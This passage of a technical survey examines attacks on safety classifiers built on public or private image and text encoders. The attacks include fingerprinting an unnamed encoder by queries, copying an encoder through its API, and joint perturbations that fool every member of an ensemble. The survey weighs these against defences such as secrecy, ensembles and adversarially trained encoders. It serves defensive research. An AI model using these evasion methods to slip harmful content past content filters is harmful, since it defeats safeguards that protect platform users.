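None of this measures what an attacker can do by changing text, or affects a builder who keeps the same frozen encoder. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently from the way their noise does, and they recommend retraining the head after every update.

A builder who monitors only a head's confidence could miss a drop in its accuracy. In these experiments, average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 when accuracy dropped to 51.7 percent, and 72 percent of the head's errors had a confidence above 0.8. A logistic head is confident whenever a score is far from the boundary, and noise can push a score far to the wrong side. To notice the drop, the builder would have to test the head on fresh examples with known labels.

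## Whether keeping the encoder secret helps

Attacks through the encoder need its weights, or at least a good substitute for them, so an obvious defence is to keep the encoder private. The case for doing this rests on four premises:

1. Attackers can't tell which encoder the classifier uses.
2. They can't copy it.
3. Attacks computed on public encoders don't transfer to it.
4. Attackers who have only the classifier's answers need so many queries that the attack is too slow or too easy to notice.

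"Private encoder" can mean three different things, and the premises matter to different degrees for each.

| Encoder | What the builder hides | What the attacker can try |
|---|---|---|
| Public encoder that the builder doesn't name | The name | Identify the encoder with queries, then download it |
| Public encoder that the builder has fine-tuned | The changes to the weights | Attack through the original encoder |
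| Encoder trained privately from the start | All the weights | Copy the encoder, attack through other encoders, or rely on queries |

### Identifying an unnamed public encoder

Only a few public encoders are popular, so an attacker can test them one by one. For each candidate encoder, Wang and colleagues searched for an image whose embedding is all zeros. A linear head computes Wz + b, where z is the embedding from the classifier's actual encoder. If the candidate is the right one, z is 0, only the constants b remain, and all classes get nearly equal scores. Otherwise, z is not 0 and the scores usually differ widely.

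The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the scores are spread across classes. It is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when one of many classes gets everything. Across seven classifiers, each built on a different encoder, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right encoder and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The test even distinguished two versions of the same network that Google released at different times.

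This test needs the scores for every class, which many services don't return. It also failed on the traffic sign and flower classifiers, whose builders had retrained some or all of the layers. With only two classes, the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.5, so right and wrong candidates are harder to tell apart. An encoder that scales every embedding to length 1 also can't produce an embedding of zeros.

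*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows how to identify a classifier's encoder using only the top label it returns for each query. For each candidate encoder, the attacker pairs ordinary photographs with synthetic images that have nearly the same embeddings under that encoder. A classifier built on that encoder should give both images in a pair the same label, whereas under a different encoder the embeddings differ, so the labels are less likely to match. The attacker picks the candidate whose pairs get matching labels most often.

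Chen and colleagues tried this on 126 classifiers built on seven encoders. The method identified the encoder of 50 classifiers with one pair per candidate, 120 with ten pairs, and all 126 with fifty. Fifty pairs for each of the seven candidates takes 700 queries. When the right encoder wasn't among the candidates, the method named a wrong one for 5 of 18 classifiers and gave no answer for the other 13.

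### Why a head with two answers reveals less

When the classifier has only two classes, a wrong encoder's pairs often agree by chance. If the right encoder's pairs always agree and a wrong encoder's pairs agree only by chance, 1/c of the time for c classes, each agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the right encoder by c. Raising the odds by a factor of 100 therefore takes one agreement with 100 classes and seven with two classes.

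Real heads can be less informative than this. On three dog-and-cat classifiers built on the encoder VGG16, pairs made for the related VGG19 agreed 66, 76 and 86 percent of the time. On classifiers with 100 classes, such pairs agreed between 4 and 13 percent of the time. If a wrong candidate's pairs agree 76 percent of the time, the attacker needs about 17 agreements to reach odds of 100 to 1. That is still not many, and the 126 classifiers that Chen and colleagues identified included all 21 dog-and-cat classifiers.

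A safety head might be harder to test than a dog-and-cat classifier, because it may pass almost any strange image. If it gives every image the same answer, every candidate's pairs agree and the attacker learns nothing. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs, the classifiers often gave all the noise images one label, and even 100 pairs per candidate identified only 82 of the 126. To get both answers from a safety head, an attacker would have to send some pictures that it flags, and a platform may suspend the account that uploads them.

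The attacker can identify the encoder without the candidates' weights. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) only sent images to the candidate encoders and read the embeddings they returned. They identified the encoder behind 16 of 18 image classifiers, at an estimated cost of up to $100 per candidate, and got no answer for the other two. They also identified, from seven candidates, the version of CLIP inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures.

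The newest results, which are for text, come from *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which tested document search systems that each used one of 53 encoders. The simulated attacker tried to identify the encoder from a list of 19 candidates, so for the other 34 the correct answer was "none of them". The attack was right every time when the system showed its full ranking of documents, 94.3 percent of the time when it showed three results in no particular order, and 92.5 percent of the time when it showed only an answer that a language model had written from them. All these outputs carry more information than a yes or no. Even so, not naming a public encoder gives a builder little protection against an attacker who can send a few hundred queries.

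### Copying an encoder through its interface

Some companies sell embeddings but keep the encoder's weights secret. A customer can still copy the encoder by collecting embeddings for many inputs and training another network to reproduce them. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) did this with text encoders from OpenAI and Cohere, starting from the public encoder BERT, and reports that the copies mimicked the originals accurately and at low cost. The paper suggests that an attacker could use a copy to write text that the original encoder ranks too highly. But a copy can be good at search without having the same weaknesses as the original, so its accuracy doesn't show how well attacks would transfer.

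These methods for copying an encoder depend on seeing its embeddings. *StolenEncoder* (2022) explains that the usual way of copying a classifier works poorly for an encoder, because that method's training loss is designed for classes. A safety classifier that returns only a verdict gives outsiders no embeddings. If it returns the score of a logistic head, they see only one weighted sum of the several hundred numbers in the embedding. A private encoder is therefore much harder to copy when its owner uses it only inside a classifier than when the owner also sells its embeddings.

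Owners who do sell embeddings can try to detect copying. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) relies on the fact that an ordinary customer's inputs concern a few topics and so fall in a small part of the embedding space, while somebody copying the encoder needs inputs from all over it. The defence estimates how much of the space each user has covered and makes the embeddings less useful to those who have covered a lot. *BESA* (2025) presents an attack designed for encoders with defences that, like B4B, alter the embeddings they return.

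Attackers may not need a copy of the encoder. Fu and colleagues matched embeddings by estimating gradients from the encoder's outputs, which took 20,000 queries per image. At their assumed price of $0.0001 per query, each image costs about $2. An attacker matching a few pictures would cover only a small part of the embedding space, so a defence that looks for queries spread widely across it might miss the attack. But the images in this experiment were small and started as random noise. Evading a safety classifier is harder because the result must still look like the harmful picture.

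### Translating between embedding spaces

Embeddings from different encoders can't be compared directly, but the spaces often have similar structure. If an attacker has embeddings of the same inputs from a hidden encoder and a public one, a simple calculation can convert one kind into the other. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) finds the matrix W that will

minimise ‖E_A − E_V W‖²,

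where each row of E_V is an image's embedding from the hidden encoder, and the same row of E_A is that image's embedding from the attacker's encoder. This is ordinary least squares, so it has an exact solution and needs no training.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to translate embeddings from one encoder to another without shared inputs. The method, vec2vec, uses two unrelated collections of texts to train networks that convert embeddings into and out of a common space. The training rewards translations that look like real embeddings from the other encoder, preserve the distances between texts, and return to the original when translated back. For twenty pairs of text encoders, the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

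The attacker needs many embeddings from the hidden encoder. For one pair of encoders, 50,000 embeddings gave a similarity of 0.74, almost as high as the 0.75 from a million. With 10,000, the similarity fell to 0.57, and the correct text was the closest match for only 1 percent of translations. Translation to and from CLIP was also less accurate. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) addresses the same problem with linear maps.

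Jha and colleagues used translation to read private data, such as the subject of an email, from leaked embeddings. They did not try to evade a classifier. Suppose, though, that a matrix M converts public embeddings into hidden ones, so that z_hidden ≈ M z_public. For a linear head on the hidden encoder,

wᵀz_hidden + b ≈ (Mᵀw)ᵀz_public + b,

so some linear head on the public encoder gives nearly the same scores. An attacker could try to learn that head from labelled examples, without ever seeing the hidden encoder.

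This holds only for inputs like those used to find M. An adversarial image moves the public embedding in an unusual way, and the same pixel changes may hardly affect the hidden encoder's embedding. Two encoders can behave similarly on nearly all ordinary inputs and still have different weaknesses. Garra and colleagues used these differences to identify encoders in the tests that showed only written answers. They optimised queries for one candidate encoder, which worked because such queries transfer poorly to the others.

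### Attacks computed on public encoders

Success rates for attacks transferred between encoders vary too widely to settle whether keeping an encoder private protects it. In the tests on detectors of generated images, between 8 and about 56 percent of attacks computed on one encoder succeeded against a detector built on another. For text, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that attacks transferred well within the Qwen family of encoders, but those computed on a small Qwen model succeeded only 10 percent of the time against one of OpenAI's.

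Builders have to worry about the best attack available, which an average over attacks can hide. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) computed attacks on 24 public models with 11 methods and tried them on other models that classify ImageNet photographs. The most damaging combination of public model and method cut an undefended model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0 percent. Keeping the weights private gave no protection against an attacker who picked that combination.

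This may overstate the danger to a private encoder. The public models did the same task as the target, and many were trained on the same photographs. A company with its own data could train an encoder that resembles the public ones less. An attacker with a single attempt also can't know in advance which combination will work best.

PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues' defence, trains the private model on adversarial images computed on a few public models. It raised accuracy under the worst attack to about 62 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2 points. The best comparable model trained to resist white-box attacks reached 36 percent and had much lower ordinary accuracy. PubDef's advantage depends on the weights staying private, because the training doesn't prepare the model for attacks computed on its own weights.

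### Attacks that rely on queries

An attacker without a useful encoder must learn from the classifier's answers. Such black-box attacks typically need at least a thousand queries per input, and a service can slow them by returning only a verdict, limiting the query rate and looking for series of similar inputs. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend all three measures. They assume that attackers cannot send many queries, which they consider realistic for tasks such as login checks, where one failed attempt may expose the attacker. The assumption is weaker on a platform where new accounts are free, since an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

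A private encoder makes each query less useful to an attacker. Fu and colleagues sent 50,000 images to a classifier built on a ResNet-50 encoder and trained copies on the labels it returned. They then tested the copies on CIFAR-10, the task the original classifier was built for.

| How the copy was built | Accuracy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Head on the right encoder | 89.4% | 92.8% |
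| Head on a different encoder (CLIP) | 72.9% | 69.1% |
| Whole network trained from scratch | 15.8% | 15.8% |

CLIP is the better encoder for this task when the head is trained on the task's correct labels, so a weaker encoder doesn't explain the weaker copy. Using the right encoder increased agreement by nearly 24 points for an attacker who learns from queries. But the copy built on the wrong encoder was still far better than no copy, and the experiment measured agreement on ordinary images, not the success of attacks made with the copy.

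Query limits and a private encoder work better together than alone. An attacker who has the encoder needs few queries or none, so limits alone do little. If the encoder is private but queries are unlimited, the attacker can use queries to make up for not having it. A private encoder helps most when the filter cleans a dataset before anyone sees the result, because the attacker then gets no answers from the filter.

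### Retraining away from the public encoder

A builder who can't train an encoder from the start can take a public one and change it. Judging by the ant and bee classifier of Wang and colleagues, ordinary retraining may change the weights too little to stop an attack. Their proposed defence therefore forces a difference. With f as the public encoder and f′ as the retrained one, it minimises the usual classification loss subject to

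Σₓ ‖a ∘ (f(x) − f′(x))‖ > D,

where the sum runs over the training images, ∘ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and a gives more weight to the features that matter most to the head. The builder raises D until accuracy begins to suffer.

On the face classifier, this cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6 to 30.9 percent, but that of untargeted attacks only from 100 to 91.5 percent. Accuracy fell from 98.55 to 95.69 percent, which triples the number of errors. On the iris classifier, accuracy rose from 88.3 to 91.0 percent, and the success rate of targeted attacks fell to 12.6 percent. It is unclear whether the targeted or the untargeted figures are the better guide for a safety head, which has only two classes.

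The defence also hides the encoder's identity. After retraining, the Gini coefficient for the right encoder was above 0.98, so the test for nearly equal scores failed. Chen and colleagues tested their own method against a slightly different version of the defence, and the method identified 7 of 21 encoders instead of all 21. Guessing among seven candidates would get about 3 right.

However, a large distance between f and f′ doesn't guarantee protection, so meeting the limit D proves little by itself. If retraining only added the same vector v to every embedding, so that f′(x) = f(x) + v, the distance could be arbitrarily large. But any two inputs with the same embedding under f would still have the same embedding under f′, and embedding matching would work as before. The drop in targeted success shows that retraining did more than this on these tasks.

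Wang and colleagues see no clear way around the defence, because the attacker lacks the builder's training data. They tested attacks computed on the original encoder, but not an attacker who retrains the public encoder on similar data with the same constraint, or who learns about f′ from queries.

### Secret tokens

*Robustness Tokens* adds a secret without changing the weights. A vision transformer, the design behind CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2, splits a picture into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. The defence adds a few extra tokens r, which the builder trains to

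maximise the average of cos(f([r, x]), f(x)) + cos(f([r, x_adv]), f(x)).

Here x_adv is an adversarial version of the picture x, computed on the public encoder without the tokens. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures as they were. The second brings the embedding of an attacked picture back toward that of the original.

Ten tokens raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from less than 1 percent to between 30 and 70 percent, with the larger versions of DINOv2 gaining most. They lowered accuracy without an attack by about 0.5 points on average. The tokens also worked against a stronger set of attacks that the training hadn't used, where accuracy was between 24 and 60 percent.

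The paper calls its attacks white-box because the attacker knows the encoder's weights, but they were not adaptive, since the attacker ignored the tokens. The paper acknowledges that attackers might train their own tokens and use them to compute better attacks. Whether that would work depends on how similar the effects of separately trained sets of tokens are. All sets are trained to undo the same kind of attack on the same encoder, so an attack that beats one set could well beat another. A builder could easily test this by training two sets and using one to compute attacks on the other, but the paper reports no such test.

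### Whether weights can serve as a key

Cryptographers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. By that standard, a classifier that is secure only while its encoder is secret is badly designed. Garra and colleagues conclude that keeping the embedding model secret adds little security.

One argument for secrecy is that cryptography also depends on secrets, and private weights or tokens could serve as the key. This works only if the secret is hard to guess and the builder can replace it after a leak. The leaked version also must not help anyone attack the replacement.

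The name of a public encoder does not work as a secret key. Choosing among 53 encoders gives less than 6 bits of secrecy, while modern cryptographic keys have 128 or more. If the name leaks, the builder can only switch to another encoder from the same short list.

Private weights are much harder to guess exactly, but attackers don't need an exact match. Attacks built on an encoder that merely resembles the secret one can transfer to it part of the time, whereas a cryptographic key with one wrong bit is normally useless. This difference is the weakest point of the comparison between a secret encoder and a key.

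The secrets that are easiest to replace have the least evidence that they protect a classifier. Robustness tokens take fewer than 200 training steps, so a builder could change them every day. Wang and colleagues took two hours to retrain the face classifier away from its public encoder, compared with several minutes for ordinary training. Replacing an encoder trained privately from the start could mean repeating the whole training. In each case the replacement also has to have different weaknesses from the leaked version, and none of these studies measured whether it does. The builder also has to notice the leak, but someone who has copied the weights can use them without leaving any trace in the service.

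### What a private encoder costs

Many builders can't train their own encoder from scratch, mainly because they lack the data. With 10 images for each of 65 people, Wang and colleagues reached 93.5 percent accuracy by building on a public face encoder. The same network did little better than guessing when trained without the public weights. If a company trains its own encoder on too little data, its classifier may miss more harmful inputs every day than attackers would have slipped past a classifier built on the public encoder.

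Private changes to a public encoder cost less but remove some of the benefits of freezing it. If each head has its own retrained encoder, the company can no longer compute one embedding and use it for search and several safety tasks. Whenever it replaces the encoder, it has to recompute any stored embeddings, retrain the heads and recheck their thresholds.

A private encoder also gets less outside testing. Researchers discovered how easily small changes disrupt DINOv2 because anyone can download it and compute its gradients. A private encoder may have the same weakness without its owner knowing, and a lack of published attacks is not evidence that it is robust. The owner can partly compensate by giving the weights to a few outside testers under a confidentiality agreement. Their attacks would show how well the classifier would hold up after a leak. Comparing them with attacks built using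 public encoders on the same inputs would show how much of the classifier's current protection comes from secrecy.

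## Whether several encoders are harder to fool than one

A builder can use several encoders instead of hiding one, so that an attacker has to fool all or most of them with the same input. An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called members, whose outputs a service combines into one verdict.

### Several heads on one encoder

An ensemble needs the least compute when all its heads share one encoder, because the service still computes only one embedding per input. This design gives no protection against an exact embedding match, which fools every head at once.

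Extra heads on the same encoder may catch an input whose embedding only nearly matches the attacker's target, since their boundaries lie in slightly different places. But heads trained for the same task on similar data tend to have similar boundaries, and the attacker can choose a target that all of them would classify as safe by a wide margin. An ensemble needs different encoders to avoid this shared weakness.

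### Averaging, voting and blocking on any flag

A service that uses an ensemble of classifiers can average their scores, take a majority vote, or block an input whenever any classifier flags it. Suppose an ensemble has three classifiers, each of which misses 30 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless inputs.

| Rule | Attacks that pass if evasions are independent | Attacks that pass if evasions coincide | False alarms if these are independent |
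|---|---|---|---|
| Block on any flag | 2.7% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Majority vote | 21.6% | 30% | 0.03% |

The value of an ensemble depends on how often its members miss the same attacks. In an ensemble of three members that each miss 30 percent of attacks, an attack must evade all three if the service blocks on any flag, but only two if it uses a majority vote. If the misses are independent, the chance of evading all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If the same 30 percent of attacks evade every member, the second and third members catch nothing that the first missed.

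Blocking a picture whenever any member flags it also increases false alarms. On a platform that receives a million harmless pictures a day, this rule would wrongly block about 29,700 of them instead of 10,000. The builder can raise each member's threshold until the combined false alarm rate is back at 1 percent, but each member then misses more harmful pictures.

An average depends on how confident each member is, so one member can change the result. If an attack pushes one member's score to 0 while the others give 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.43 and the picture passes, although two of the three members flagged it. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) tested six attacks on one image of a handwritten zero and reports that a majority vote failed against two and a confidence-weighted average against one. A single image is not enough to show which rule is better. *CEAR* (2026)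 compared two more elaborate ways of combining outputs and found that one gave stronger guarantees against small changes and the other against large ones.

### How different the members are

Attacks on one model usually work to some degree on similar models. In the tests on detectors of generated images, attacks computed on CLIP worked far better against the Swin detector than against the DINOv2 one. Adding DINOv2 to CLIP would therefore stop many more of these attacks than adding Swin, if the attacker targets only CLIP.

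*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how many altered versions of an input an attacker needs to fool every model in a group, or a chosen share of them, at least once. An ensemble that blocks an input when any model flags it is fooled when a single version fools every model. The researchers trained three groups of classifiers for handwritten digits. Models in the least varied group differed only in their random starting weights, while those in the most varied group also differed in design and training. Attackers needed more versions against the most varied group.

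Training the models on labels from a shared source removed some of this benefit. When 20 varied models learned from one teacher model's labels, breaking 85 percent of them took substantially fewer versions, although each model alone was about as easy to attack as before. Encoders from different publishers may therefore share more weaknesses than their names and designs suggest, and testing each one separately wouldn't reveal this.

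### Two defences against attacks through a shared encoder

Wang and colleagues proposed an ensemble as a defence against their own embedding-matching attack. The builder trains several classifiers, each on a different public encoder, and takes a majority vote. The attacker tailors an image to one encoder, so the other classifiers may still classify it correctly. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well this works. They describe the extra work as the one-time effort of training more classifiers, but the service also has to run every encoder on every input, so three encoders of equal size triple the computation.

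Wang and colleagues were unsure whether the defence would survive an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could match all the embeddings at once, which means searching for a change δ that will

minimise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(t)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where fᵢ is the encoder of member i and t is a harmless target. If every term reached zero, no rule for combining the members would help. Three encoders with about 1,000 numbers each impose about 3,000 conditions on a picture with 150,528 colour values, which leaves plenty of freedom. The harder constraint is the budget, since one small change has to do the work of three.

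Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, built and tested a different ensemble, whose members all come from one public network. Each member distinguishes only two classes. They made each one by removing the parts of the public network that respond least to images of its two classes, then retraining the last layers. Since each member lacks different parts, its internal representations differ from those the attacker matched.

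An ordinary classifier first assigns the input to a class. The service then picks five members at random from those trained to distinguish that class from another, and rejects the input if any of the five disagrees. The table shows the results in percent.

| Task | Defence | Accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | None | 98.1 | 92.5 | 99.8 |
| Faces | Ensemble | 91.6 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
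| Traffic signs | None | 96.5 | 43.5 | 95.2 |
| Traffic signs | Ensemble | 92.9 | 5.6 | 8.1 |

The ensemble stopped far more untargeted attacks than retraining the network away from the public encoder, which left 79 percent of them successful on faces. But the ensemble also raised the error rate on ordinary faces from 1.9 to 8.4 percent. Requiring two members to disagree before rejecting an input recovered a little accuracy but let many more attacks through. The time per image rose from 0.54 to 2.11 seconds on one processor core. Memory use grew by only 3 percent because the members share most of their weights.

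These success rates are for attackers who didn't know about the defence. When the attacker had the same reduced networks as the builder, targeted success on faces rose to 26.2 percent and untargeted success to 80.1 percent. When the attacker knew the method but not how much of each layer the builder had removed, the rates were 10.1 percent targeted and 40.0 percent untargeted. Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence still holds against informed attackers, but that is hard to reconcile with an untargeted success rate of 80.1 percent. They also seem to have aimed these attacks at a single member, so attacking several members together might succeed more often.

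The design doesn't carry over easily to a safety classifier. With 83 faces there are 3,403 pairs of classes, and the attacker can't predict which five members will check an image. A classifier with only "safe" and "unsafe" classes has one pair and therefore one member, so the builder would have to find another way to make several different members for that pair.

### Training members to have different gradients

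A builder who trains the members can try to make them fail on different inputs. If the losses of two members have similar gradients, a change that misleads one probably misleads the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)),

where gₐ and g_b are the gradients of two members and the sum runs over all pairs. The penalty is large when any pair of gradients points the same way.

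One study tested ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew the design and training data but not the weights, and who trained a similar ensemble as a surrogate. With a perturbation limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255), the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 8.6 percent for an ordinary ensemble and 50.0 percent for a diverse one. Without an attack, the ordinary ensemble was 88.9 percent accurate and the diverse one 84.0 percent. At three times the perturbation limit, the diverse ensemble's accuracy was only 11.7 percent.

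Different gradients help much less when the attacker knows all the weights. Suppose the members are linear near the input, their gradients are perpendicular, and getting any one of them to pass the input takes a change of length m. The attacker can add these changes together, because each one leaves the other members' scores unchanged. The total length for n members is √n · m, so fooling three members takes 1.73 times the change needed to fool one, and fooling nine takes three times the change.

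Real networks can do even worse than this, because their gradients change from point to point. *TRS* (2021) proves an upper limit on how often attacks transfer between two models. The limit falls when the gradients are less similar, but it is useful only if the gradients are also small and change slowly. In its white-box tests on CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients had 0 percent accuracy with a budget of 0.01. Adding a penalty for large gradients around each training image raised this to 50.5 percent. With a budget of 0.02, which is still below the usual 8/255, accuracy fell to 15.1 percent. The ensemble trained with Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty had 8.3 percent accuracy at 0.01 and 0.6 percent at 0.02.

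*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that limiting how fast each ensemble member's output can change makes that member more robust but also makes the members more alike, so more attacks transfer between them.

All these methods retrain whole networks. A builder who keeps public encoders frozen can change only the heads, and so has much less control over the gradients. Diversity then has to come mainly from the choice of encoders, and the encoder that differs most from the others may be the least accurate for the task.

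### When every member is public

An attacker who can download every encoder can train a surrogate head on each and search for one change to the input that fools them all. If the service blocks an input when any classifier flags it, the search lowers whichever classifier's score is currently highest.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) used this approach, with full knowledge of the weights, against an image classifier protected by three detectors that look for signs of tampering. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Fooling the classifier alone took an average change of length 0.11, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, which was still too small to see.

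The same study shows why transfer rates are a poor guide to an ensemble's strength. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The joint search still found small changes that fooled all the detectors, even those with low transfer rates between them. A transfer rate measures only attacks that ignore the other members. In *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that trains several input filters to have different gradients, attacks computed on one filter rarely worked on another. That test didn't include attacks on all the filters together, so it doesn't show whether the defence would withstand them.

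He and colleagues also attacked an ensemble of specialists, each trained on some of the ten handwritten digits. For every test image, they found a change that made the general classifier and all relevant specialists agree on the same wrong digit. The average change was 81 percent larger than for a single classifier.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke three more ensembles on CIFAR-10. One gave each member a different two-way split of the classes to learn, and its accuracy under attack fell from the reported 57 percent to under 5 percent. Another, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), trained members to disagree about which wrong classes were most likely. Its accuracy fell from 48 percent to 0, mostly because the new attack searched for longer than the original tests had. This method would not help a safety head, which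 has only one wrong class. The third ensemble took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. A search that averaged the members' outputs cut its accuracy to 1.5 percent.

In all these experiments the attacker knew every weight, including those of the final layers. If the encoders were public but the final layers were hidden, the attacker would have to rely on surrogates. Surrogates trained on good data came close to white-box success against single encoders, so they would probably work against several, but none of these studies tested that.

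### When at least one member is private

A private member of an ensemble protects the service only if it can block an input on its own. Suppose two members are public, the third is private, and the attacker can always fool the public ones. In a majority vote, the two public members outvote the private one, so every attack passes. Averaging fails too, because if the public members each give a score of 0.01, the average is only 0.34 even when the private member gives a score of 1. If the service instead blocks any input that at least one member flags, an attack passes only when it also fools the private member. If 30 percent of attacks do that, 30 percent pass.

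The attacker can raise this chance by computing the attack on many public encoders at once. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) computed universal perturbations on collections of public CLIP-type encoders and tested them on nine encoders outside those collections. At each step, the method works mainly on the encoders that the perturbation currently fools least, so adding encoders to the collection takes relatively little extra computation. The perturbation budget was 12/255, and the paper measures success as the share of the original accuracy that the perturbation destroyed.

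| Encoders in the collection | Average success on unseen encoders |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 16 encoders. With the largest collection of encoders, success varied by task, from 57 to 98 percent across eight sets of images. Perturbations computed on convolutional networks, an older design, worked poorly against vision transformers, but those computed on transformers also worked against convolutional networks.

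Several CLIP-type encoders from different publishers may therefore make a weak ensemble. If a perturbation made each of three encoders fail on 75.6 percent of a set of pictures, all three would fail together on at least 27 percent of the set, or on 43 percent if their failures were independent. But these perturbations were designed only to cause errors, not to get a "safe" verdict, and all nine test encoders were CLIP-type. A private encoder trained differently on other data might resist much better.

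Blocking an input whenever any member flags it has a weakness if the attacker can send queries. Once an input fools all the public members, the service's response depends only on the private member, so the attacker can use queries to identify or copy that member almost as if it were the only one. This requires inputs that fool the public members, but an attacker who has their encoders can check most inputs in advance with surrogate heads.

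## Encoders trained or adapted to resist attack

Attacks through an encoder work because a small change to an input can move its embedding a long way. A builder could make these attacks harder by using an encoder whose embeddings move less. For a linear head, the builder can work out how much this helps with a short calculation.

### A bound for every linear head

Let s(x) = wᵀf(x) + b be the head's score, and suppose the head flags an input when s(x) is at least 0. If the attacker adds a change δ, the constant b cancels out of the difference:

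s(x + δ) − s(x) = wᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this product is at most the length of w times the distance the embedding moves. So for every change within the budget,

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is the largest distance that any such change can move the embedding of x. If a harmful input's score is greater than ‖w‖ · ρ(x), no attack within the budget can get it past the head.

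Suppose a logistic head has ‖w‖ = 5 and gives a harmful picture a score of 2, a probability of 0.88. If the embedding can move at most 0.3, the score can fall by at most 1.5, to 0.5. The probability is then 0.62, so the head still flags the picture. If the embedding can move 1.2, the bound allows the score to fall by 6, to −4, a probability of 0.02. The attacker gets the full drop only if the embedding can move that far directly opposite to w.

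The distance ρ(x) depends on the encoder, the input and the budget, but not on the head. An encoder with a small ρ therefore limits attacks on every linear head built on it, even if the attacker knows the head's weights. The head still has to give harmful inputs scores well above the threshold, since an input close to the boundary needs only a small movement to cross it. Smaller weights don't help by themselves, because halving w and b halves both the bound and the score.

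For a smooth non-linear head, the score's maximum rate of change takes the place of ‖w‖. A random forest like the one in NVIDIA's jailbreak detector has no such maximum, because its score jumps whenever an embedding value crosses one of the trees' thresholds.

### Whether robustness carries over to a new task

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a version of this bound for any number of classes. They also tested it by freezing a network already trained to resist attack on ImageNet and training linear heads for three new tasks.

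| Pictures | Average largest movement found | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (scenes) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects) | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

On ImageNet pictures, the average movement was 1.27. The encoder's robustness carried over to the scenes but mostly or entirely disappeared on the other two tasks. Nern and colleagues think this is because the pictures in those two tasks, only 32 or 28 pixels wide before enlargement, look very different from the ones the encoder was trained on.

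The bound is conservative. Only 56.2 percent of the scene images met its condition, and all of those withstood the attack, but so did many images that didn't meet it.

A builder can measure these movements without labels, before training a head. For a safety classifier, the measurement should include harmful pictures, since an encoder may be stable on ImageNet's animals and objects but not on the pictures the classifier has to catch. A gradient search may miss the largest movement, so the result doesn't prove that larger movements are impossible. The size of the movements is also a poor way to compare encoders, because multiplying all of an encoder's outputs by ten makes every movement ten times as large without making the encoder any easier to attack.

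*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect an encoder's robustness to carry over to classifiers built on it. In the simplified network it studies, which has one hidden layer, ordinary pre-training can produce an encoder that is optimal for its original task but leaves later classifiers easy to attack. Under the paper's conditions, adversarial pre-training makes later classifiers robust, even if their builders train them only on ordinary data.

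### Two ways to train a robust encoder

Adversarial training runs an attack on the current weights at each step, then adjusts the weights so that the attack does less damage. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, compare two ways of doing this for CLIP. FARE uses no labels. It starts from the original encoder f₀ and trains a new encoder f to

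minimise the average of max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²,

where the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. Attacked pictures should therefore get nearly the embeddings that the original encoder gave the clean ones.

TeCoA uses labelled pictures and CLIP's text encoder. If tₖ is the text embedding of the name of class k, and y is the correct class, it will

minimise the average of max −log( exp(cos(f(x + δ), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x + δ), tₖ)) ).

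TeCoA trains the encoder to keep an attacked image closer to the name of its own class than to the names of other classes. According to Nguyen and colleagues, TeCoA does better on the classes used in training, and FARE does better on new ones. They train one encoder with each method, repeatedly average the two sets of weights into a third encoder, and report that it outperforms both.

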